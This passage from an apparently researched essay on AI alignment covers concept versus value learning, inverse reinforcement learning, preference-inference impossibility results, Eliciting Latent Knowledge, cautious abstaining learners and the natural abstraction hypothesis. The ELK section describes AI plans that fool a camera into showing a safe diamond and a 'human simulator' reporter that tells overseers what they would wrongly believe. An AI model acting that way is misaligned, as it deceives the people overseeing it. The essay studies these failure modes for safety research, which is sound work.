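Miles holds that a system needs people's values to extend their concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue the reverse, that a system needs people's concepts to infer their values. For example, someone may stand in a bike lane because they don't know what one is, and an observer who doesn't realize this might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

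Their work uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. The goals take the form of a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each outcome or action. The standard method assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the situation. The researchers' alternative infers the reward and the person's simplified picture, T̃, together. If ζ is the path that the person took, Bayes' rule gives

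P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

So a strange path can count as evidence of an unusual goal or of a mistaken picture, depending on which explains it better.

To compare the two methods, the researchers built small grid mazes containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid-looking blocks. Some squares in the blocks, called notches, were a lighter blue and passable. Simulated walkers either understood that they could pass through notches or treated every block as a wall, and they preferred either pink or yellow, which made four scenarios. Each scenario showed a walker's path through three mazes. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred pink but didn't understand the notches, and could reach the pink goal in only one maze. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

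The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. The table gives the share who identified the preference correctly.

| Walker | Prefers pink | Prefers yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the notches | 99% | 98% |
| Doesn't understand the notches | 70% | 98% |

People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's answers and at 0.757 with the standard method's. These correlations are based on only four scenarios, and the second is not statistically significant. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so the study is stronger evidence that people can use such information than that they look for it unprompted. The joint method's task was also easy, because the researchers had specified which misunderstanding to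 consider. They acknowledge that real situations contain countless more features and that a hard-coded list would not be enough.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, January 2024), a follow-up, makes the general case for aligning concepts before values but reports no new experiment. It gives the example of young children who think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. A child and an adult might both want to share the juice equally and still disagree about whether they had done so. The paper recommends that systems refine their concepts by interacting with people, as people do with each other in conversation.

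If values depend on concepts and concepts depend on values, a system can't finish learning one before it starts on the other. It may still be able to infer both at once, as the maze study's joint method did. But that method succeeded partly because it assumed that people plan sensibly given their own understanding of the world.

### Learning the values as well

Miles's third premise describes a data set that its designers have kept free of values, but language models train on text full of reviews, quarrels, advice columns and court judgements in which people call things cruel or fair and argue about whether the word fits. Some developers also train models on explanations of the values they want the models to have. Someone who accepts Miles's argument can therefore reply that a system should learn the values too.

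This seems to be the right reply to the argument as Miles stated it. The text even contains records of people extending their concepts. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong's favourite example is the declaration that "all men are created equal". Its writers did not have votes for women in mind, but Armstrong sees a relatively straight line through history from their words to the suffragettes. Training on the intervening arguments gives a model examples of how people got from the old use of a principle to a new one, which a list of questions about diamonds could not provide.

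Such historical cases make poor tests, however, because the model's training data includes how they turned out. The model could classify women as covered by the principle simply by repeating what people now believe. A better test would use a situation that arose after the training data ended and compare the model's judgement with the one people reached after discussing it. Researchers would need to ask many people about each case to measure how much they agree, since a model can't be expected to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other.

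A language model is roughly in the position of an outsider who has read everything the insiders wrote. It might become very good at predicting what they will say, but it is a separate question whether anyone could work out from those predictions what the insiders want, and more data of the same kind can't answer it.

### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Most people would say he wants money and overestimates his chance of winning. The table lists this explanation and three others that predict the same purchases.

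| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Money | Sensibly, except that he overestimates his chances |
| Perfectly rational | To buy a ticket every Friday | He does what he wants most |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Not to buy a ticket on any Friday | He does what he wants least |
| No preferences | Nothing | He follows a fixed routine |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that explanations like the last three exist for any behaviour. They split a person into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a *policy*, a complete rule for what to do in each situation. A pair fits the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. The rational pair gives a reward of 1 to the action π chooses and 0 to every other action, and its planner picks the action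 with the highest reward. The anti-rational pair reverses the sign of every reward, and its planner picks the action with the lowest. The third pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help. Asking the man what he wants doesn't help either, because his answer is also behaviour, and it is consistent with all four explanations.

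Simplicity was the natural way out of this sort of difficulty in the case of functions that flip on an arbitrary date. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, written K. Take any pair (p, R) that fits, including the ordinary explanation. Running p on R produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into the rational pair. So

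K(rational pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where *c* is the length of those few lines. The same reasoning covers the anti-rational pair and the pair with no preferences. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanations there could be.

Reversing the signs in the ordinary explanation gives another that is about equally complex and predicts the same behaviour. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't let a system determine whether the man wants money or wants to avoid it.

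These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the ordinary explanation had a one-character name. This is a mild form of Goodman's point about "green" and "grue". Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the ordinary explanation is considerably more complex than the other three, because it has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. The result about reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture.

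The theorem matters more for some concept-extension tasks than for others. A system that only has to predict whether people will call a patient dead needs their policy and can ignore what they want. A system that has to extend "dead" in the way best suited to people's aims, perhaps in cases where they would answer carelessly, needs to separate their aims from their mistakes. Miles's argument concerns revisions that people would make in light of their values, so which task it involves depends on whether a hasty or confused revision counts.

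### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* that it can't derive from observation alone. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. The theorem applies to people too, yet they often agree about what a third person wants, so they must share some of these assumptions.

A common assumption in machine learning is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. In one version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose that tea is worth one unit more to someone than coffee. The assumption then predicts that they will choose tea about 73% of the time. If coffee were worth one unit more, it would predict about 27%. Each choice of tea favours the first hypothesis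 by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so ten in a row favour it by about 22,000 to one, which breaks the tie between *R* and minus *R*.

But the same calculation makes a system almost certain, after ten Fridays, that the man enjoys buying lottery tickets for their own sake. Noisy rationality allows for random slips but treats a repeated mistake as a preference. Other researchers have added particular biases to the planner, such as short-sightedness, and the maze study did much the same for inattention. These additions help only with the biases that somebody has thought to include.

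One could also assume that people are mostly right when they say what they and others want. A system could then learn from the many remarks in its training text such as "he only wanted the money" or "she didn't mean it". Nearly everyone makes this modest assumption in daily life, and it rules out the anti-rational explanation. The theorem therefore shows that someone has to supply a starting assumption, not that learning people's values is hopeless.

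The assumption works less well when people's statements conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments from 1974 in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say about their values. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong lists several ways to proceed, including relying on people's feedback as it stands, idealising it in ways they would approve of, or starting from their preferences about what their preferences should be. These could lead to different extensions of the same concept, and he does not yet know which would work best.

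## An attempted impossibility proof, and what a cautious learner can guarantee

Miles held that a system can't learn from value-free questions how people would extend their concepts to strange situations. In February 2022, Alex Flint and co-authors tried to formalize a version of this claim in their essay *Implications of automated ontology identification*. They supposed that someone had built a system that extends human concepts with a safety guarantee, and looked for an absurd consequence. They found a consequence they consider very odd, but no formal contradiction, so the essay is not an impossibility proof.

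### The vault and its two reporters

The essay takes its setting from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which places the diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators operated by an AI system. The system's central part, the *predictor*, takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera would record next. The system searches through many sequences, and people approve those whose predicted videos look good. But the video could look the same whether a sequence keeps the diamond safe or swaps it for a fake.

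To predict what the camera will show after a plan tampers with it, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. So one could train a second part, the *reporter*, to read that computation and answer people's questions about the diamond. The training examples have to come from plans people understand, because those are the only plans for which people can answer the questions reliably.

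Two different reporters would fit such examples. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point lies inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever the person would be right, which covers every training example, but they differ when a plan fools the camera. Mistakes in the training answers would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces people's mistakes and so fits the data better. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index of posts on the subject, described this as an open problem in 2025, and researchers were still posting attempts to solve it in 2026.

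### What the essay requires of a reporter

Flint and co-authors start with a yes-or-no question and a set of cases in which it has a true answer. Some of these cases form an *easy set*, which people can answer perfectly and recognise as easy. For the vault, the easy set might contain every plan that uses only one actuator. In their other example, the predictor translates Hungarian essays into English, and the question is whether an essay is about astrology. The easy set there contains essays that use only a child's vocabulary.

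A reporter trained on the easy set must be conservative. It must also be *helpful*, which means it answers YES to at least one case outside the easy set. Helpfulness alone is trivial to achieve, since a reporter that always answers YES is helpful.

Some predictors may contain nothing a reporter could use. A giant lookup table, for example, might predict the video perfectly without representing a diamond anywhere. The essay therefore considers only predictors that do *useful computation*, meaning that some simple function of their intermediate values gives conservative and helpful answers. The function might, for example, average the activity of two particular neurons and answer YES if both were active. An *automated ontology identifier* is a method that takes such a predictor and some correctly labelled easy cases, and always finds a conservative and helpful reporter. "Ontology" here means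 the concepts that a person or a model uses to describe the world. The essay leaves "simple" undefined because its argument doesn't depend on the definition.

### The iteration

If such a method existed, one could apply it repeatedly.

1. Use it on the easy set to get a first reporter.
2. Collect the new cases to which this reporter answers YES. There is at least one, because the reporter is helpful, and all the answers are right, because it is conservative.
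3. Add these cases to the easy set. Their labels are as good as the ones people supplied.
4. Train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and find a reporter for the larger easy set.
5. From now on, answer YES whenever any of the reporters does. None of them ever wrongly answers YES, so the combination never does either.
6. Go back to step 2 with the newest reporter.

A *fixed point* is a stage at which the procedure has nothing more to add. The essay claims that a fixed point answers every case correctly, provided that one can always find a predictor that does useful computation while any case remains outside the easy set. The proof is that the procedure stops only when no such predictor is available, and by assumption that happens only when the easy set includes every case.

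As stated, the assumption is slightly too strong. The procedure adds only YES cases, so once it has found all of them, no conservative reporter can be helpful, even if some hard NO cases remain outside the easy set. We can instead assume that useful predictors are available until the procedure has found every YES case. It then stops with exactly the true YES cases, so it still answers every case correctly.

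The essay acknowledges that the procedure might never reach a fixed point. A reader gave an example in which every round solves new cases but makes little progress. Suppose the easy set contains only Hungarian essays of up to 100,000 characters, and each new reporter can handle essays one character longer if the extra characters are blank spaces at the end. The process could go on forever without classifying an essay with a single new word. Flint and co-authors replied that they might need a stronger guarantee, under which each round solves some percentage of the remaining cases. At 10% per round, about half a percent would remain after 50 rounds.

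Flint and co-authors conclude that a system with these guarantees either doesn't generalise at all or generalises very far. They find the second possibility unreasonable, because a finite set of answers about simple plans would determine whether the diamond is "in the vault" in every situation, including ones so strange that people would first have to decide what they meant by the phrase. That decision would depend on their values, and the data set contains no information about those. They tried to turn this into a contradiction. One idea was to use David Wolpert's theorem that no device can infer the opposite of its own output, but that would have ruled out only some self-referential questions.

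Even a successful proof would rule out only the automatic extension of concepts from limited examples. People could still study a model's internal workings and decide for themselves how its concepts relate to theirs.

### The mirror-imaged dog

Flint and co-authors argue that a system meant to extend a concept some distance and then stop would already need to know people's values to know when to stop. They gave an example in the discussion that followed the essay. A robot surgeon operates on a pet dog, and the question is whether the dog will be healthy afterwards. One possible plan turns the dog's entire body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and the dog could no longer live on food made of the ordinary forms. An owner who had never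 heard of these forms would find nothing wrong, even at the autopsy.

If a plan turned the diamond into its mirror image instead, the diamond would still be in the vault and nobody would mind. A system can learn from ordinary cases that moving or rotating the dog or the diamond makes no difference. Mirroring them is about as simple geometrically. Flint and co-authors think a system would have to know what people value in each to tell that mirroring is harmless for the diamond and disastrous for the dog. Engineers could add a rule about mirror images, but the same problem would come up with some other transformation.

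Some of the knowledge the system needs here is biological. A very good predictor could foresee that the dog will starve, and Flint and co-authors agree that the owner would discover the problem by asking whether the dog will be able to eat. Values matter because somebody has to know that this question is worth asking. But stopping safely takes less knowledge than stopping at exactly the right place. A system that refused to answer any question about mirror images would be needlessly cautious about diamonds, but it wouldn't cause a dog to starve. Flint and co-authors accept that refusing would be good in both cases, but they don't see how a system would learn to do it. They say that an outright ban on very sophisticated plans would work, but that whoever adopted it would lose out to competitors with laxer standards.

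### Objections to the argument

Several readers objected that iteration can't create information. Anything the second reporter learns from the first one's answers must already be implicit in the original examples, so a learner that had already drawn every justified conclusion from them would gain nothing by studying its own conclusions. Flint and co-authors agreed that iteration shouldn't work, which was why they presented it as an absurd consequence. They added that the objection doesn't settle how much information the original examples contain. If the examples contained enough to decide every case, iteration would just be a slow way of extracting it.

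One reader also objected to the requirement of perfect reliability, imagining a system with 20 on-off switches, which has about a million possible states, half of them safe. If a reporter that labels the safe states one by one is wrong once in 1,024 times, it will make about 500 mistakes, and each mistake becomes training data for later rounds. Flint and co-authors accepted that they would probably have to weaken the requirement, and suggested training several reporters and answering YES only where all of them do. If two reporters each wrongly answer YES in 1% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so in only 0.01% of cases. If they make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 1%. Using different sensors for each reporter might reduce the overlap, but the reporters could still share some mistakes because the sensors all record the same world.

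Another reader proposed that the system's confidence should fall as it moves away from the original examples. The paradox arises only because the procedure gives its own guesses the same weight as people's answers.

The most important objection is to the assumption that a useful predictor is always available. A reader identified this assumption as the main source of the surprising result, since it requires the easy set, perhaps together with the training method, to contain all the information about the full set of cases. The essay argues that it would be surprising to reach a point where no prediction task could teach a model enough to solve even one more case. In the discussion, Flint and co-authors added that if generalisation ran out at some easy set, automated ontology identification as they define it would be impossible. That is true, but it makes the definition very demanding. A system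 that went well beyond the first easy set and then safely stopped would be extremely useful, but it would not meet the definition.

The set of cases also seems to grow during the essay, as another reader noticed. At first it includes only cases where the question has an objective answer, and one may leave out awkward ones, such as a vault that contains the diamond as dust. Later it seems to include situations in which people would have to adjust their concepts before they could answer. If the set leaves those out, a reporter can answer every case correctly without anticipating any value-laden revision, and there is no mystery about where it learned people's values. If the set includes them, it's much less plausible that a useful predictor is always available. The essay partly addresses this by arguing that confining a system to familiar cases doesn't help, because a guarantee that *would*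 hold for unfamiliar ones still needs explaining. But an engineer could offer a guarantee that covers only the familiar cases.

Flint and co-authors also asked how there could be any guarantee if some cases have no true answer. A reader replied that the reporter would have to recognise easy cases and solve some hard but clear ones, but could answer "ambiguous" to the rest. A planner could then look for plans that get a clear YES. If it can find a way to leave a diamond in one piece, nobody needs to know whether the diamond would still be the same one after a machine took it apart and reassembled it molecule by molecule. This seems right for a planner with many options. But the reporter still has to recognise which cases are ambiguous, and the dog's owner would have regarded the mirror-imaged dog as a clear case.

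One reader suggested a simpler argument for impossibility. If two possible settings give the same answers in all the easy cases but different answers in some further case, a conservative reporter can't tell which setting it is in, so it must answer NO to that case. Flint and co-authors replied that this proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that nobody can learn to tell cats from dogs. Which side is right in a particular case depends on how many settings count as possible.

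### A learner that stops safely

Suppose the cases are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the true concept has the form "YES up to *t*" for some *t* from 0 to 10. There are eleven such concepts. A person labels 3 as YES and 7 as NO, and four of the concepts are consistent with both labels.

| Concept that fits both labels | 0 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES up to 3 | YES | NO | NO | NO | NO |
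| YES up to 4 | YES | YES | NO | NO | NO |
| YES up to 5 | YES | YES | YES | NO | NO |
| YES up to 6 | YES | YES | YES | YES | NO |

A learner that answers only where all four concepts agree answers YES from 0 to 3 and NO from 7 to 10, and abstains on 4, 5 and 6. It is conservative because one of the four concepts is the true one. It is also helpful because it answers YES to 0, 1 and 2, which nobody labelled.

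Suppose the learner now adds its own answers to its data, as in the essay's iteration. All four concepts already fit those answers, so the answers rule none out, and 4 to 6 stay open however often the learner repeats the step. The procedure has reached a fixed point without answering every case. The essay's assumption fails here because no reporter can safely answer YES to 4 while "YES up to 3" remains possible. Two answers from a person would be enough to find *t*. The learner can ask about 5 first, then about 6 if the answer is YES or about 4 if it is NO.

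So a learner can go beyond its examples and stop safely without knowing anything about people's values, because it assumes that the concept has the form "YES up to *t*". If every possible labelling of the eleven numbers were a candidate, 512 would fit the two examples. As in the no-free-lunch theorems, half of those would label any given new number YES and half would label it NO, so the learner could never answer a new case.

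A family of intermediate size, in which the concept can be any unbroken range such as "YES from 2 to 5", gives an intermediate result. Sixteen ranges include 3 but not 7. They all exclude 8, 9 and 10 but differ on 0, 1 and 2, so the learner remains conservative but stops being helpful. One more example, labelling 1 as YES, would establish that 2 is also YES and make the learner helpful again. If the true concept were "YES from 2 to 5" and the learner had considered only concepts of the form "YES up to *t*", it would have wrongly answered YES to 0 and 1, and nothing in its data would have revealed the errors.

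The essay could leave "simple" undefined, but anyone building a safe reporter would have to define it, because the definition determines which candidates the reporter must consider. If the human simulator and the direct translator both count as simple, a reporter that answers only where they agree will never approve a plan that fools the camera. A reader similarly suggested, about Miles's pilots, that a system could decline to judge anyone with experience but no licence. For the dog, the candidates would have to include a concept of "healthy" that depends on whether the dog has been mirror-imaged. An engineer who had never heard of left-handed molecules might leave that concept out, and one who allowed for every conceivable exception would have a system that answered almost nothing. The worry about values therefore becomes a worry about who chooses the candidates and what they know.

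### Theorems about learners that never err

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed this learner's rule, which is to answer only where every concept in the assumed family that fits the data gives the same answer. The rule never errs if the true concept belongs to the family and the training labels contain no mistakes, because the true concept is then one of those that fit the data. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other rule that is certain never to err can answer more cases. If a rule answered YES where a concept that fits the data gives NO, it would be wrong if that concept were the true one.

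This reasoning doesn't depend on where new cases come from, so the answers are right even for cases quite unlike the training examples. A promise about *how many* cases the rule will answer does depend on it. Suppose that new cases come from the same source as the examples, and that the family contains a finite number |F| of concepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new cases on which the rule abstains is then at most a constant times

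(|F| + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where *m* is the number of training examples. Ten times as many examples cut this bound to about a tenth.

Infinite families can be much worse. A linear classifier separates YES from NO with a straight line, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. Even for this simple family, El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a distribution of cases for which any learner that must never err has to abstain on everything. They get useful guarantees for more convenient distributions, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. They also show that a computer can apply the rule to linear classifiers without listing the remaining ones. The computer adds the new case to the training data, first as a YES and then as a NO, and abstains if a straight line can separate the data both times.

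The structure of the family matters most. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) points to a quantity called the *star number*, which determines the best abstention rate that a never-erring learner can promise for every distribution of cases. It is the size of the largest set of cases on which some concept in the family can have any single answer changed, with the other answers in the set kept the same, and still match a concept in the family. For concepts of the form "YES up to *t*", the star number is 2, however many numbers there are, because only the last YES and the first NO can change alone. When every labelling is a candidate, the star number equals the number of cases.

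A learner that must be certain can need far more examples than one that is allowed to guess. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015), a survey of this research, gives the example of a concept that applies to exactly one string of binary digits. If the strings have 20 digits, there are 1,048,576 candidates. A learner that guesses NO until it is wrong makes a single mistake, while one that must be certain may need to see 1,048,575 strings before it knows which one is the YES.

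Permitting a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of times a learner may have to abstain. Suppose a family contains a million concepts, and a person supplies the right answer whenever the learner abstains. Each answer eliminates at least one concept, so a learner that never errs abstains at most 999,999 times. Balsubramani describes a method that abstains at most 2,000 times if one mistake is allowed, and at most 300 times if two are. These limits are for the worst case and still assume that the true concept is in the family, but they are a reason to think carefully before requiring zero mistakes when one or two would be tolerable.

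Applying any of this directly to a large neural network is hard, because nobody can list the concepts it might have learned from its data. Engineers commonly have a network abstain when its confidence score is low, but El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the best rule doesn't come from a threshold on such scores. The network that learned to tell snow from grass might classify a wolf on a lawn with high confidence, even though the concept "wolf" fits its training data equally well and gives the opposite answer.

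### Cases unlike the training examples

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) asked what a learner can guarantee when the new cases could be anything, including cases an adversary chose to cause mistakes. Similar problems can arise without an adversary, as when a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 is given scans of patients with COVID-19. Their learner receives the new cases in an unlabeled batch and proceeds as follows.

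1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the family for a concept that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a small share ε of the new cases.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat the search on the cases that are left. If there isn't, answer the cases that are left.

The true concept agrees with the classifier on every training example. If the classifier were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the new cases, the search could still find the true concept and would not have stopped. The learner needs to see the new cases first because otherwise an adversary who found one mistake could repeat it thousands of times. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up, notes that such unlabelled examples are provably necessary.

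With *n* training examples and *n* new cases, one can set

ε = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

and have the guarantee hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *d* is the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its concepts can label in every possible way. It is 1 for "YES up to *t*" and 2 for unbroken ranges. For *d* = 1 and a probability of 95%, 10,000 examples give an ε of about 5.4%, and a million give about 0.65%. The same figure limits how often the learner abstains on ordinary cases like those in training.

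The 5.4% is a share of all new cases, including those on which the learner abstains. If the learner abstained on 95% of the new cases, all its answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

No learner can guarantee that it will answer many unfamiliar cases, either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the abstention rate on new cases is at most the rate on ordinary ones plus the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 1, the learner may abstain on everything. In one of their experiments, a version of the method trained on lower-case handwritten letters was tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It was highly accurate on the letters it answered, and most of those it rejected were capitals, which a person would still have to read.

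Like El-Yaniv and Wiener, they mostly assume that the true concept belongs to a known family, and even a small departure from this assumption can greatly weaken the guarantee. If the best concept in the family is wrong about a share η of cases, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below the square root of η. If η is 1%, for example, that limit is around 10%, up to a constant factor.

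They also assume that the same concept determines the right answers during training and afterwards. They note that for a system that detects illegal images, this assumption fails when the law changes. Miles's argument is about concepts that change like this. If a learner had considered only heart-based definitions of death, all its remaining concepts would have classified a patient in the middle of a heart transplant as dead.

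## The argument that the world itself fixes the right concepts

A learner that answers only where its candidate concepts agree can avoid mistakes, but only if the right concept is among them. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks the world itself greatly narrows the choice. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, people, neural networks and many other learners arrive at roughly the same concepts, because those concepts summarise the information useful for prediction. Experiments can test this claim, unlike David Lewis's theory of reference.

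### Why most details drop out

*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which Wentworth posted in 2021, breaks the hypothesis into three claims.

1. For most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is a tiny part of the information in it.
2. The summaries that carry this information are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries.

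The argument for the first claim is that noise destroys detail. Suppose some balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy. A tiny uncertainty about the position of one ball grows with each collision, until an observer knows nothing useful about where any of them are. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so an observer can still use only those three numbers for prediction. Similarly, somebody looking at a tree from across a field can't tell where its molecules are, because the air scrambles that information.

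Wentworth adds that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. Billions of things could affect the speed of a sled on a slope, but experimenters get consistent speeds by controlling perhaps a dozen.

The third claim also depends on predictors having limited capacity. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest could predict the forest without a separate concept of a tree. Brains and neural networks can't handle that much information, so the ones that predict well have to rely on compact summaries. Wentworth's August 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* points out that various networks trained only for prediction have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

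An early test of the first claim used randomly generated networks of variables. According to a summary in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information shared by two distant groups of 110 variables had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This result supports the first claim but does not test the second, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

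### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. A *latent* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without being an observation itself, such as the bias of a coin. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows Λ, neither part carries further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
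- *Redundancy*: each part on its own is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone who doesn't know this flips it 1,000 times. Either half of the flips gives an estimate of the bias that is typically within about two percentage points, so the bias is approximately redundant. It also mediates between the halves. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees 350 heads in the first half has good reason to expect about 350 in the second, while someone who knows the bias is 70% will expect 350 whatever happened in the first half.

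Other summaries of the same flips meet only one of the conditions.

| Summary | Are the halves independent given the summary? | Does each half reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| Which side the coin favours | No | Approximately |
| The full record of the first half | Yes | No |

Knowing which side the coin favours isn't enough, because a coin that favours heads might land heads 55% or 95% of the time, and the first 500 flips would still help to predict the other 500. The full record of the first 500 flips contains too much, because it includes their order, which nobody could work out from the other 500.

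Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both halves but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. This is because Alice's latent can be worked out from either half, so the halves have that information in common. Bob's latent must contain all the information the halves share, or one half would still help him predict the other. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and Alice and Bob can translate in both directions.

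Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might use the full record of either half as his latent. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each half alone reveals her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors. In a numerical example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given only the second batch, her uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first would average 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the flip of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that first result.

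Natural latents don't always exist. If Carol flips the coin only twice, the flips are correlated, because heads on the first suggests a bias towards heads. But because all four results are possible, she can't infer anything certain about one flip from the other, so nothing meets both conditions exactly.

The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into parts. It establishes only that a translation exists, and that translation may be very complicated. For example, a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest determines where the trees are, but somebody would still have to write the program that finds them. In the vault example, a natural concept of a diamond could guarantee that a direct translator exists, but not that training would find it instead of the human simulator.

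### Exact concepts with unclear members

One critic of the hypothesis asked where to cut a rosebush to get a rose. One could cut anywhere along a stretch of stem, which seems to imply a continuous range of slightly different rose concepts. Wentworth replied that a concept, like a cluster of data points, can be precise even when its membership is vague.

Suppose two equally common species of flower have petals that average 10 and 20 millimetres in length, with the same spread around each average. After measuring enough flowers, botanists will know both averages to a fraction of a millimetre. But a flower with 15-millimetre petals will still be equally likely to belong to either species, however many others they measure. Two learners could have the same concepts of these species and still sort that flower differently.

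This seems a good answer to the critic, but it helps more with some kinds of extension than others. A cautious system could abstain on the flowers between the clusters, whereas a doctor may have to decide whether to treat a patient as dead. Knowing the exact centre of the cluster of dead patients won't help if the patient is on its border.

### Similar representations in different networks

If the third claim is true, networks with different designs and training data should represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that their representations are becoming more alike and converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper gives three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn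 simpler solutions.

A network that has seen only pictures is hard to compare with one that has read only text, because their internal numbers have no common units. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with a caption. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision network represented as most similar to it, and the ten captions that the language model represented as most similar to its caption. The score is the average share of the first list that matches the second. It would be 1 for identical lists and about 0.01 for unrelated ones. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, an average of fewer than two matches out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

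Supporters of this argument also cite evidence that some of the representations in networks resemble people's. Language models that learned only from text represent the similarities between colours much as people perceive them. Other studies found that image similarity in vision networks roughly matches human judgments, and that activity in networks partly matches activity in the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the same model of reality, larger networks and networks that learn from both pictures and text should match them more closely. These findings are encouraging for colours and ordinary objects, but they don't test whether a network would extend "healthy" to a strange case as a person would.

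Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since shown, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that some measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is that deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best match among them is more likely to be high by chance. To estimate the inflation, they shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions. After correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on the ten-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

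Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a problem with the neighbour measure too, because its scores can fall as the set of items grows. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car. In a set of millions, a vision network might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car. For one such pair, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores fell much less for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models.

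When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% as neighbours rather than the nearest ten, the score for pictures and text stayed stable as the set of items grew. So the networks seem to share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Longer captions brought the arrangements closer only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the difference.

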